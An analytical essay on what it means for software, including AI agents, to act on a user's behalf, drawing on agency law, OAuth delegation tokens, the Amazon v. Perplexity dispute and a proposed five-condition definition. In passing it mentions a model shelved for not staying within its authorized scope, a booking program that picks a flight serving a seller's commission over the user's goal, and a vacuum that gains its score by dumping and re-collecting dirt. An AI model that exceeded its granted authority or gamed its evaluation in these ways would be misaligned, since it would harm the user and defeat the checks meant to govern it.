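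Suppose a friend secretly orders a cake for Ana's dinner in Lisbon. The cake is for her benefit, but she hadn't planned to order one, didn't give permission and won't be billed for it. Now suppose Ana misses the dinner and a rival gives the speech she was going to give. He speaks in her place, but the speech doesn't benefit her, she didn't agree to it, and nobody treats his words as hers.

Ana lets a neighbour pick lemons from her tree for his own lunch. He has her permission, but he isn't doing a job for her, she gains nothing, and the picking is his own act. This is a case of permission without authority, since authority normally means permission to act in someone's place. Finally, a thief uses Ana's password to order a drum kit from her account at an online shop. The shop's terms treat every order from an account as the account holder's, so the order counts as hers until she disputes it.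 She had no use for a drum kit, wasn't going to buy one and hadn't allowed anyone else to buy one.

"The program bought flight C on Ana's behalf" is true in two senses, false in a third and debatable in a fourth. The program acted in Ana's place, since she would otherwise have booked the flight herself. The purchase also counts as hers, at least for the airline, which charged her card and printed her name on the ticket. But it didn't benefit her, and whether she authorized it depends on how one reads "for Friday".

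### Standing that comes from someone else

Dictionaries often explain "on behalf of" in terms of benefit. Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, argue that benefit is a separate matter. In their example, John picks up Sally's pencil because he is kind, while Chris picks it up because he is about to ask her for a favour. Both benefit Sally, but only John acts for her sake. Neither acts on her behalf in Edlich and Vandieken's sense, because neither relies on any right of hers to pick up a pencil.

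In their analysis, A acts on B's behalf when A acts on claims, duties or powers that derive from B's, and the act essentially involves doing so. A claim is something that others owe B. A power, in this sense, is an ability to change what people owe one another, for instance by voting, promising or buying. They distinguish two ways of acting on someone's behalf:

- A representative replaces the other person within some domain. Some of her claims, duties and powers pass to the representative, who can act on them while she can't, although they remain primarily hers. Examples are a lawyer who negotiates for a client and a proxy who casts someone's vote.
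- A supporter stands beside the other person. When a man on the metro insults Sarah, another passenger, Kyle, confronts him about it. Kyle relies on Sarah's claim not to be insulted, but she can still speak for herself.

Kyle doesn't need Sarah's permission, and in the example he even assumes that she would rather let the matter pass. A representative usually needs authorization, but not always from the person represented. Parents, for example, can act for young children without the children's authorization.

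On this analysis, some of the usual examples of software agents don't act on anyone's behalf. Anyone may look up fares to Lisbon, so a program that only does that doesn't rely on any claim or power of Ana's. Edlich and Vandieken point out that lawyers, too, do some things for clients that aren't representation, such as looking for useful information. A mail filter is different because it relies on Ana's right to open and delete her mail. A travel program would act on her behalf, in this sense, only when it logged into her account or paid with her card.

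The idea of replacement fits a proxy vote well, since the voter can't vote too. It fits Ana's booking less well, because she can still buy a flight herself while the program looks for one, so she hasn't lost the power she gave it. Edlich and Vandieken allow for partial replacement, in which a client keeps some powers over the matter she has entrusted to a lawyer. But their definition requires that the representative can use a power and the other person can't. If Ana keeps the power to buy, the program uses it without replacing her, and they define support as derived standing without replacement. Taken literally, this puts the booking program in the same class as Kyle, who can't spend Sarah's money or commit her to anything.

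One could repair the definition by requiring that the program's use of the power bind Ana, rather than that she lose the power. Representatives would then differ from supporters in that their actions are attributed to the person they represent.

Edlich and Vandieken also separate whether someone is a representative from whether the representative acts well. If a lawyer signs a contract for a client, it still binds the client even if everyone later agrees it was a mistake. But if the client authorized the lawyer to sign only one specific agreement, any other agreement the lawyer signs doesn't bind the client. By this standard, flight C is a bad purchase on Ana's behalf if her permission covers it, while a ticket for 320 euros isn't a purchase on her behalf. On their analysis, the extent of her permission depends on the norms of the setting, and for booking programs those norms are still rather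 unsettled.

*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) explains proxy agency through attribution, in which something one person or group does counts, under the right conditions, as something another has done. For example, when a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation has filed for bankruptcy. This depends on roles that a community accepts, since a signature has its effect only because other people recognize the signer's position.

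The account explains how an airline can treat the program's order as Ana's, and it doesn't require her to give up any power. But the thief's order for a drum kit also counts as Ana's under the shop's rules. To exclude the thief, we have to include authority among the "right conditions", and then we also need an account of authority.

It is also unclear whether a program can be a proxy, since Ludwig writes about persons and groups. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) treats proxy actions as intentional collective acts to which both parties contribute, as when a landlord sells a property through an estate agent. If a booking program has no intentions, it can't contribute in this way, and Ana would be acting alone, using the program as an instrument. *Proxies as Extending Agents*, a talk abstract from the Czech Academy of Sciences, compares proxies with tools and argues that in some cases the person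 represented has truly acted through the proxy. It also asks what the proxy must do so that this person isn't alienated from the action. At the airport at ten on Friday night, Ana would probably not say that she had chosen flight C, even if the airline's records showed that she had.

### What the law requires

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, defines agency in section 1.01 as a fiduciary relationship, one that carries a duty of loyalty. The relationship arises when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf" and under the principal's control.

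This definition uses the phrase we are trying to explain. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text based on the Restatement, also describes an agent as someone authorized to act on your behalf. So does the English lawyer Guenter Treitel, in a definition quoted in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law (2012). The circularity is less of a problem here than in Croft's definition of a software agent, because the law attaches other conditions and duties to the relationship and explains them separately.

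One condition is that both parties consent, although neither needs to use the word "agent". European law on representation is broader on consent. The encyclopedia's *Authority of Agents* (2012) describes authority that comes from the law regardless of what the principal wants. Parents have it for their young children, and someone who looks after another person's affairs without being asked may have it too. A neighbour who takes in Ana's parcel might be in the second group, but he isn't her agent under section 1.01.

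Control means the principal has the right to give instructions during the work, whether or not she uses that right. A trustee may manage money entirely for a child's benefit without being the child's agent, because the child can't tell the trustee what to buy. Ana has a fair amount of control if the program shows her a flight and waits for her approval, but very little if it pays within a second of her request.

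The duty of loyalty applies directly to the 15 euros. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.02 forbids the agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. The principal can consent to such a benefit, but only if she knows the facts that matter. If the company were Ana's agent, it would breach its duty by selling her flight C for a secret commission from the airline. Taking a secret commission on flight B would breach the same duty, even though flight B gets her to the dinner.

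This protects Ana only if the company is her agent, and its terms may state that it sells on the airline's behalf instead. A disloyal act can also still be done on someone's behalf. An agent who takes a bribe, for example, is usually still an agent. In law, as for Edlich and Vandieken, acting for someone's benefit is mostly a standard for judging representatives, and a person who falls short of it can still be a representative.

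Authority depends on more than the literal request. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it done. Under section 2.02, agents should interpret the principal's words in light of what they reasonably understand her objectives to be. A human travel agent who knew only Ana's sentence might have authority to buy flight C, which fits that sentence, but one who also knew about the dinner would not.

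This treats scope better than any definition of software agents does, because it connects what Ana permits with what she is trying to achieve. It is awkward to apply to a program, which may not believe anything, but a court could perhaps ask what a reasonable person with the program's information would have concluded. A program that had read Ana's calendar would then have less authority than one that hadn't, because it had better evidence that she wouldn't want flight C.

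The law can also attribute an agent's act to someone who did not authorize it. Suppose Ana writes to the airline that a human travel agent books all her flights, and privately tells him to keep every ticket under 300 euros. If he buys one for 320 euros, he exceeds his actual authority, but the purchase probably binds her because the airline reasonably relied on her letter. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Ana would have to pay the airline and then complain to the travel agent. An unauthorized purchase can also bind her later if she learns the facts and accepts it, for example by using the ticket.

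### Programs as tools

None of these rules applies directly to the booking program, because the Restatement requires principals and agents to be persons. Its commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

Treating programs this way made practical sense. A program can't enter an agreement of its own, has no money to pay damages, and isn't deterred by a lawsuit. If the law had treated it as an independent party, someone harmed by its mistakes might have had no one to sue.

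US contract statutes nevertheless use the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines it as a computer program or other automated means used to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar definition. The term is misleading because the uniform act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it, so unlike an agent in the legal sense, it does not have to consent to the role and owes no duty of loyalty.

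These provisions were meant to make automated contracts valid. Under the uniform act, two programs can form a contract even if no one knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Under the federal act, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The federal act relies on the idea of attribution but doesn't explain it, leaving other law to determine when an action is attributable.

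The tool theory is convenient for the airline, which doesn't have to ask whether Ana authorized a particular purchase, just as it wouldn't ask whether her finger slipped on the keyboard. Ana bears the risk of the program's mistakes. That seems fair if she chose the program and can switch it off, but less fair if its maker earns money from the mistakes.

It is also hard to tell whose tool the booking program is. Ana gives it the request, but the company wrote it, runs it and can change it. The answer can matter in small ways, such as whether Ana can undo a mistaken booking. Under the uniform act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to correct the error. If Ana picks the wrong Friday, she might be able to undo the booking if the program belongs to the seller, but she might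 not if it is her own tool, because she made the error before the seller received what looked like an ordinary order.

The uniform act anticipated that programs might later learn to act more autonomously, and suggested that courts could adapt the definition if that happened. A language-model agent that compares flights, reads a calendar and decides whether to ask a question is probably the kind of program it anticipated, but such an agent still can't owe Ana money.

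### One party's act as another's

Jones and Sergot (1996), in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, developed a logic for rules under which one thing counts as another. An institution, in their sense, can be anything with such rules, including a church, an auction house or an airline's sales system. The logic has three expressions that matter for Ana's booking:

- E_x A means that x brings it about that A;
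- A ⇒_s B means that A counts as B under the rules of institution s;
- D_s A means that A holds according to institution s.

If A counts as B in s, then D_s(A → B) is true. If D_s A and D_s(A → B) are both true, so is D_s B. These two principles are enough to derive a sale to Ana from an act by the program.

Let s stand for the airline's sales system, p for the program and a for Ana. "Sent" means an order for flight B has arrived with Ana's payment details, "ordered" means there is an order for flight B in her name, and "seat" means the airline owes her a seat on that flight.

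1. D_s E_p sent. The airline's system has registered that the program sent the order.
2. E_p sent ⇒_s E_a ordered. Under the airline's rules, the program's sending the order counts as Ana's ordering the flight.
3. E_a ordered ⇒_s seat. An order by Ana counts as a sale to her.
4. D_s(E_p sent → E_a ordered), from 2.
5. D_s E_a ordered, from 1 and 4.
6. D_s(E_a ordered → seat), from 3.
7. D_s seat, from 5 and 6.

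Line 5 means only that, according to the airline, Ana ordered the flight. Dropping the D_s to conclude that she actually ordered it would be invalid, since she may have been asleep. Ana and the airline can therefore both be right when she says that she never ordered the flight and the airline replies that, under its rules, she did.

The derivation doesn't mention Ana's permission, and it works equally well for flight C. Norman and Reed traced responsibility for the purchase to Ana's delegation, but here she needn't have done anything, because the attribution comes entirely from line 2, the airline's rule. A more careful airline could change that rule to count an order as Ana's only if it comes with proof of her permission and stays within the stated limits. This would stop the thief but still allow flight C.

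Jones and Sergot also distinguish having a power from having permission to use it. A priest can validly marry a couple even if his church has forbidden him to. Similarly, Ana might forbid the program to buy anything without asking her, but if it still has her card details, it can place an order that the airline treats as hers.

Gelati, Rotolo, Sartor and Governatori (2004), in *Normative Autonomy and Normative Co-ordination*, distinguish representation, the capacity to act in a principal's name, from a mandate, a duty to do what the principal has requested. Users tend to give a program both together, but it can have either alone. If Ana gives the program her card details but no request, it can act in her name but has no duty to do so. If she asks it to buy a ticket but gives it no means of paying in her name, it has a mandate it lacks the capacity to carry out on her behalf.

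Suppose she gives it both, and her bank declines any payment of 300 euros or more. The table shows how four purchases would turn out.

| Purchase | Takes effect in Ana's name | Fulfils her request as worded | Gets her to the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight B, 240 euros | yes | yes | yes |
| flight C, 290 euros | yes | yes | no |
| a Thursday flight, 200 euros | yes | no | yes |
| a Friday morning flight, 320 euros | no | no | no, because the bank declines the payment |

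The Thursday flight shows why a capacity and a duty need separate treatment. The program breaks its mandate by buying the ticket, but the airline has still sold Ana a seat. For flight C, the capacity and the duty are consistent, but neither helps her.

### Permission in a token

Online services often check a token, a digital record of what a program may do, before accepting the program's request. With OAuth, a widely used system of this kind, Ana can let a program use one of her accounts without giving it her password. The technical standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another, for example when it has to call a second service for the same user.

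The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation, and the difference appears in the token. If the booking program impersonates Ana, it has her rights within some context, and the airline can't tell the program from Ana there. If she delegates to it, the program keeps its own identity, and the airline can see that the program is acting and that it represents her.

| Field | What it records | Value for Ana's booking |
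|---|---|---|
| sub | the person the token is about | Ana |
| act | the party now acting for her | the booking program |
| aud | the service that should accept the token | the airline |
| scope | the permissions it carries | buy a ticket |
| exp | when it expires | midnight on Thursday |

An impersonation token has no "act" field, so the airline sees only Ana. It can still attribute the purchase to her, but it has no record that anybody acted on her behalf. If something goes wrong, neither she nor the airline can easily show whether she clicked the button herself.

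Tokens can also record a chain of actors. If the booking program hands the purchase to a reseller's program, the new token can name the reseller's program as the actor and put the booking program in a second "act" field inside the first. Services are supposed to consider only Ana and the current actor when they decide whether to allow a request, and to treat earlier actors only as information. An airline would know that the booking program was involved, but that wouldn't affect whether it sold the seat.

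Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) propose to extend this to AI agents in *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a draft rather than an adopted standard. Ordinarily, a user consents to an application, which may run several agents. In the draft, the application names the agent that would act, the user approves that agent, and the agent proves its identity before it gets a token that identifies both the user and the agent. The user's approval is close to the consent that section 1.01 requires from a principal, but proof of identity is a poor substitute for the agent's agreement.

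A scope such as "buy a ticket" is also crude. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), another standard, lets a program request more detailed permissions, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain merchant. A token could probably specify everything in Ana's sentence this way, including the day and the price. It would leave out the dinner unless somebody added it, and no field records whether a purchase is good for her.

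Still, a service that checks a token can refuse an unauthorized request regardless of the program's goal. This is useful because programs don't always stay within their limits. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

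### Amazon against Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. In RFC 8693's terms, Amazon was objecting to impersonation.

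Amazon and Perplexity disagree about who is acting when an AI agent visits Amazon's store. Amazon treats the visit as Perplexity's act. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that the suit accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' private accounts through Comet and its agent. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity answered that the only relevant access was by Comet's users. It later told the appeals court that an agent directed to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

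Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case. In March 2026, a district judge applied it and barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later and set it aside on August 4.

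The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes the steps:

1. A user gives the assistant an instruction in the browser on her own computer.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
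4. The browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, not an AI tool, and concluded that the user accesses Amazon. It therefore found Amazon unlikely to succeed against Perplexity under the Act. The judges also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

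This is the tool theory again, and it isn't entirely convincing as an account of who acts. The court acknowledges, in the opinion as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), that the assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". Whoever sends those instructions chooses where to click. If Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers, the user's request and the clicks could stay the same, but the court's main reason for attributing the access to her would be gone. Where the browser runs may be a sensible test in a law about computer access, but it would be an odd way to decide who bought flight C.

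The court seems to have been aware of this. It limited its ruling to "access" under the hacking law and to the assistant's interactions with Amazon, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

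Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Muse's users saw a message stating that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions of use that Amazon's customers have agreed to.

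That argument can succeed even if every visit is the customer's own act. Ana can give a shopping program only the permissions she has herself. If she has agreed not to send agents into the store, she breaks the agreement when she sends one, and attributing the visit to her makes Amazon's case against her easier. An agent that buys things for a user therefore needs the user's authority to spend the money and perhaps also the seller's authority to enter the store.

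Amazon's spokesperson argued that applications that make purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The comparison is reasonable on openness, since a delegation token would give Amazon the information it says it lacks. But it doesn't settle whether a seller should also have a veto. An airline that could refuse every independent booking program could leave Ana with only the programs that earn the airline the most money.

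In the latest ruling, on December 1, 2026, a California federal judge trimmed Amazon's amended suit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a hearing in November, the judge had indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might also be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). When an employee visits the store to test the assistant, no one can attribute the visit to a customer.

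## A combined definition tested on hard cases

The definition tested here doesn't come from any single author. It is a combination of the accounts of task, goal, delegation and authority explained so far. A program carries out a task on behalf of a user when:

1. the task has a stated evaluation;
2. the user has delegated the task to the program;
3. the program's behaviour is directed at the task, and would change if the user changed or withdrew it;
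4. the program stays within the authority the user has given it;
5. the program settles whatever the request leaves open by the user's goal.

"Carries out" means "works on" here, since a program can act for Ana even if no seats are left. The definition doesn't require the program to learn, plan or run continuously. It defines a relation between a program and a person, and someone who wants to define "software agent" could add those requirements separately.

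### The conditions in symbols

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u, p | the user and the program |
| T = (Env, S, V) | a task, made up of an environment, the possible starting states and an evaluation that scores histories |
| Del(u, p, T) | u relies on p for T, through a request that she addressed to p or to whoever runs it |
| R | the requests that p accepts from u |
| s(T, r) | p's average score on T over the starting states when r is u's request, with r = ∅ if she has withdrawn it |
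| N(h) | the things p does in history h that need u's permission |
| A | the things u has permitted p to do in her place |
| O | the options open to p, including asking u, that fit both T and A |
| b ≻ a | p's information gives it reason to think that u would prefer b to a |

| Condition | In symbols | Draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V gives a score to every history of Env that begins in S | Goodwin; Wooldridge |
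| 2 | Del(u, p, T) | Falcone and Castelfranchi; Norman and Reed |
| 3 | s(T, T) > s(T, ∅), and s(T, T) > s(T, T′) for every T′ in R that conflicts with T | Kenton and colleagues; MacDermott and colleagues |
| 4 | N(h) ⊆ A | Edlich and Vandieken; Jones and Sergot |
| 5 | whenever p takes an option a, no b in O has b ≻ a | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |

Condition 2 doesn't require the program to agree to anything, because software can't consent as a human agent does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also notes this difference. For a booking program, the nearest equivalent of consent is probably the company's offer of the service.

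Condition 3 compares what the program does under different requests. Suppose a booking program gets Ana a Friday seat 90% of the time when she asks for one, and never when she asks for Thursday or cancels. Its scores on the Friday task for these three requests are 0.9, 0 and 0, so it passes. The Lisbon hotel's program, which brings every guest to the city by Friday afternoon, might score 0.9 in all three cases. It would then fail, even if Ana is pleased with the result, because her request makes no difference to the score.

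Other people's requests can distort this comparison. If Ana and a colleague have both asked a program to watch fares to Lisbon, it will keep watching for the colleague after Ana cancels. A tester therefore has to remove the colleague's request before varying Ana's. Permissions raise a similar problem. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access after one person withdraws a grant, as long as another, independent grant still supports it.

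### Seven cases

| Case | User and task | Verdict | Deciding condition | Is the verdict credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payroll program | employer; pay the right wages on the 25th | passes | 3 | yes, if acting for someone doesn't require being an autonomous agent |
| thermostat | householder; keep the room at 20 to 22 degrees | passes | 2 | yes, with the same proviso |
| coffee cup | drinker; hold the coffee | fails | 3 | yes |
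| computer virus | its author; spread and delete files | fails if nobody can call it back, passes if it takes orders | 3 | doubtful for the virus nobody can call back |
| spell checker that corrects as one types | writer; correct the spelling | passes if the writer turned it on | 2 | only partly |
| booking program that picks C | Ana; a Friday flight under 300 euros | fails | 5 | doubtful |
| second program hired by the first | Ana; the same flight | passes if she allowed the booking program to pass the task on | 2 | yes |

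The payroll program failed Franklin and Graesser's test for autonomous agents, but it passes the combined definition because it pays different people, or pays on a different day, when the employer changes the instructions. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) proposes a theory, which he hasn't tested empirically, that separates whether a system is an agent from whether it has a mandate. A mandate is a record of what someone has authorized the system to do for them, which they create and can revoke. Ferreira calls a system that has a mandate but doesn't meet his other requirements for an agent, such as weighing how much a situation matters, a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. He puts scheduled automation rules in this class, and a payroll program that starts itself on the 25th is very similar to such a rule.

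He puts the thermostat there too. Its setpoint is a minimal mandate, because the person who sets it gives the device a job and can change or cancel that job. This helps determine whether the householder or the manufacturer delegates the goal. The householder delegates it if she can turn the dial. If the factory fixed the temperature permanently, she has no request to make, so the device fails condition 2 with her as the user.

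The cup is a good test of the conditions, even though it isn't a program, because Luck and d'Inverno count it as an agent. Their definition requires only that the cup serve a goal. Condition 3 requires the goal to affect what the cup does, and the cup fails it because it holds coffee equally well whether or not anyone wants it to.

A virus that its author controls remotely meets the definition, which seems right because it works for the author much as a hired burglar would. The author has no right to use other people's computers, but A contains whatever the user has permitted, whether or not she was entitled to. If condition 4 required her to be entitled, the virus would act on nobody's behalf, and its author could use that as a defence. A virus that nobody can recall is a harder case. Franklin and Graesser mention that users may be unable to recall mobile agents on the internet. Such a program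 fails condition 3 because no new request can reach it, although its author released it to do a job and most people would say it is still doing that job for him. One could weaken condition 3 to cover only requests made before the release, but then a user would have no claim on a program that ignored her cancellation.

The definition can classify two identical spell checkers differently, depending on whether the writer turned the checker on or it came on by default. Ferreira similarly holds that a setting that only adjusts a service the system already provides isn't a mandate, but that the same setting can be one if a person records it as an act of delegation. This is consistent, but it makes the classification depend heavily on a checkbox. A writer who has known about the checker for years and left it on has presumably come to rely on it, so leaving it on could reasonably count as delegation.

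The booking program fails condition 5 even if Ana's sentence is its only information, because that sentence alone gives it good reason to avoid C. A program passes if it buys C because an old calendar entry puts the dinner on Saturday, since its information supported leaving late.

The verdict also depends on who counts as the user. Suppose u is the company and T is "sell the flight with the highest commission among those that fit the customer's request." The company set that task, the program would sell something else if the company changed the task, and the company wants it to sell C. So the program acts on the company's behalf when it sells C, whether or not it also acts on Ana's behalf.

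The second program has two possible users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as "an entity, human or AI" that makes the initial request, and gives the example of a chatbot consulting a medical agent. By this definition, the reseller's program acts for the booking program. That alone tells us little, because condition 5 then requires the booking program's own ranking of histories, and the only rankings that program could supply are Ana's and the company's.

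Whether the reseller's program also acts for Ana depends on what she allowed. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorizing AI agents, includes "depth-bounded" delegation, in which a task may pass along a chain of at most K steps. If K is 1, Ana has delegated only to the booking program. If K is 2, the reseller's program can also act for her, provided it receives no more authority than the booking program had. It must also receive notice when she cancels, or it fails condition 3.

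### Dropping a condition

Each row below describes a program that fails one condition and passes the other four.

| Condition dropped | A program that would then count | What the definition loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one that Ana asks to "make my trips nicer", with nothing to settle whether it has | a difference between doing the task and not doing it |
| 2 | one that overhears Ana asking a human assistant for a flight, and puts a free hold on a seat | a difference between helping someone and acting for her |
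| 3 | the hotel's program, after Ana has asked it to get her to Lisbon by Friday afternoon | any influence of her request on what happens |
| 4 | one that reads Ana's private messages without permission, learns about the dinner and buys flight A | her control over the means |
| 5 | one that buys flight C | her evening |

Condition 1 requires an evaluation but doesn't guarantee a good one. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It can get the best score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They also recommend judging an agent by the state of the environment rather than by its own opinion of its performance, because otherwise it could succeed by deceiving itself. V is consistent with this advice as long as the histories it scores contain only external states. A booking program is then scored on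 whether the airline has a reservation, not on whether the program writes "done".

The eavesdropping program shows why condition 2 is needed. It follows Ana's words closely and would cancel its reservation if she told her assistant to forget the trip, so it might pass condition 3. But she didn't address it and isn't relying on it, and she may end up with two reservations. Ferreira requires an instruction to come from someone with authority over the agent and to be addressed to the agent. Anything else the agent hears is only evidence about what people want.

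Condition 4 rules out less when the user grants broad authority. *Overlaying Governance* also describes "full" delegation, in which the agent acts for someone without constraints. Under full delegation, A contains everything the program could do in the user's place, so only condition 5 still protects her.

### Definition or standard

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the program, the user and the task, while conditions 4 and 5 concern what the program does on a particular occasion. A program that breaks condition 4 or 5 might therefore have stopped acting for the user, or it might still be acting for her, but badly.

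For condition 4, the answer depends on whether the question is about a single act or the whole relationship. If the booking program reads Ana's private messages without permission, that act isn't on her behalf, just as a lawyer's signature on an unauthorized contract doesn't bind the client. But the program is still working on her flight at her request. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls it a violation of the relationship between principal and agent when an agent uses a customer's access to collect training data for its maker, and a relationship has to exist before anyone can violate it. Condition 4 therefore belongs in the definition of an act on someone's behalf, but not in the test for whose agent a program is.

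Condition 5 looks much more like a standard, partly because programs can meet it to different degrees. On a strict reading, a program fails it by buying flight B when its information slightly favours A. Ferreira measures such shortfalls as "agency loss", the value of the best behaviour the mandate allows minus the value of what the agent did. Suppose again that the trip is worth 500 euros minus the fare if Ana gets to the dinner, and nothing otherwise. The loss is 0 for flight A, 60 for B and 320 for C. Ferreira defines this loss only for behaviour within the agent's authority and scores violations separately, so a good outcome doesn't offset an unauthorized act. Any cut-off between 60 and 320 would separate B from C, but the idea of acting for someone doesn't determine where to put it.

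There is also a practical reason to keep condition 5 out of the definition. If a program had to serve Ana's goal in order to act on her behalf, then the worse a company's program treated her, the more easily the company could escape its duties to her by arguing that the program had never acted for her. The law avoids this problem by treating a disloyal agent as still an agent, and the same approach works for programs. Ana's complaint about flight C is stronger if the program was acting on her behalf and failed to serve her goal.

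A program that always picked the worst flight compatible with its customers' requests would meet conditions 1 to 4. The definition may therefore look too weak, since it seems perverse to say that such a program acts on its customers' behalf. But the program is probably also following someone else's instructions, like a lawyer who takes money from the other side, and the definition allows a program to act for two parties at once.

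An agent should still have to meet condition 5, even though it is no longer part of the definition. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents fails, warns that an agent may satisfy a system's evaluation but fail the person who delegated the task, often in ways that are hard to notice. An agent can meet conditions 1 to 4 and still fail in this way, so anyone who used only those conditions to approve a booking program would approve the one that buys C.

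### Whether anyone needs a sharp definition

Many people who work on agents would regard all this as unnecessary. Russell and Norvig treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems. They point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Franklin and Graesser add that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and that they have them because they have no content.

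Bradshaw reports a related view, that a program is an agent because people ascribe agency to it, not because of its attributes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett, recommends that people stop debating whether the systems they build will "be agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, given what they know about it.

Legislators can also regulate agents without defining them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's AI Act deliberately doesn't define "agent". It regulates AI systems, a category broad enough to include agents, so that lawmakers don't have to revise the text whenever designs change.

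These arguments are convincing about the word "agent", but they apply less well to "on behalf of". How an observer views the program doesn't affect whether Ana sent the request or whether she permitted purchases under 300 euros. This is true even of Luck and d'Inverno's cup. The waiter may see it as an agent or as clutter, but he makes a mistake if he clears away tea that a customer is still drinking. Ascription matters more for conditions 3 and 5, which depend on which alternative requests a tester tries and how an observer describes the program's information.

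The usual reply to the objection is that some decisions need a yes or a no, such as whether Ana owes the airline 290 euros. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in the UK, says it isn't clear who, if anyone, will be legally responsible for what an agent causes. The person who deploys it may not know what it will do or intend the result. Conditions 2 and 4 would help establish whether Ana had authorized the purchase. They wouldn't determine who should bear the loss, because a legislature could reasonably make the company pay even when the program was acting for Ana. Courts can also divide damages between parties, so not every question about liability has a yes-or-no answer.

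Access to a website is a clearer case, since a server has to accept or refuse each request. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that an account holder have the right to let an automated proxy use the account for her. She could revoke the permission, the proxy would act as her representative and not as a new account owner, and it could do only what she was already entitled to do and had authorized. Revocation and limited scope correspond roughly to conditions 3 and 4. Nothing in the proposed definition corresponds to condition 5, which is sensible, because a website's operator can't judge whether a purchase is good for the customer.

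The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows that courts can answer such questions without a general definition. The two courts reached opposite results, but each gave a definite answer about one kind of act. The appeals court called Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). The phrase "for statutory purposes" allows a different answer under another law.

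Evaluation also needs definite answers, though perhaps less often than people claim. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) argues that the lack of an accepted definition makes research on agents harder to reproduce. Yet the work it builds on proposes a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Researchers can still compare results if they report the threshold they used. But none of the five components concerns the person the agent works for, so a program could score highly on all of them and still buy flight C every time.

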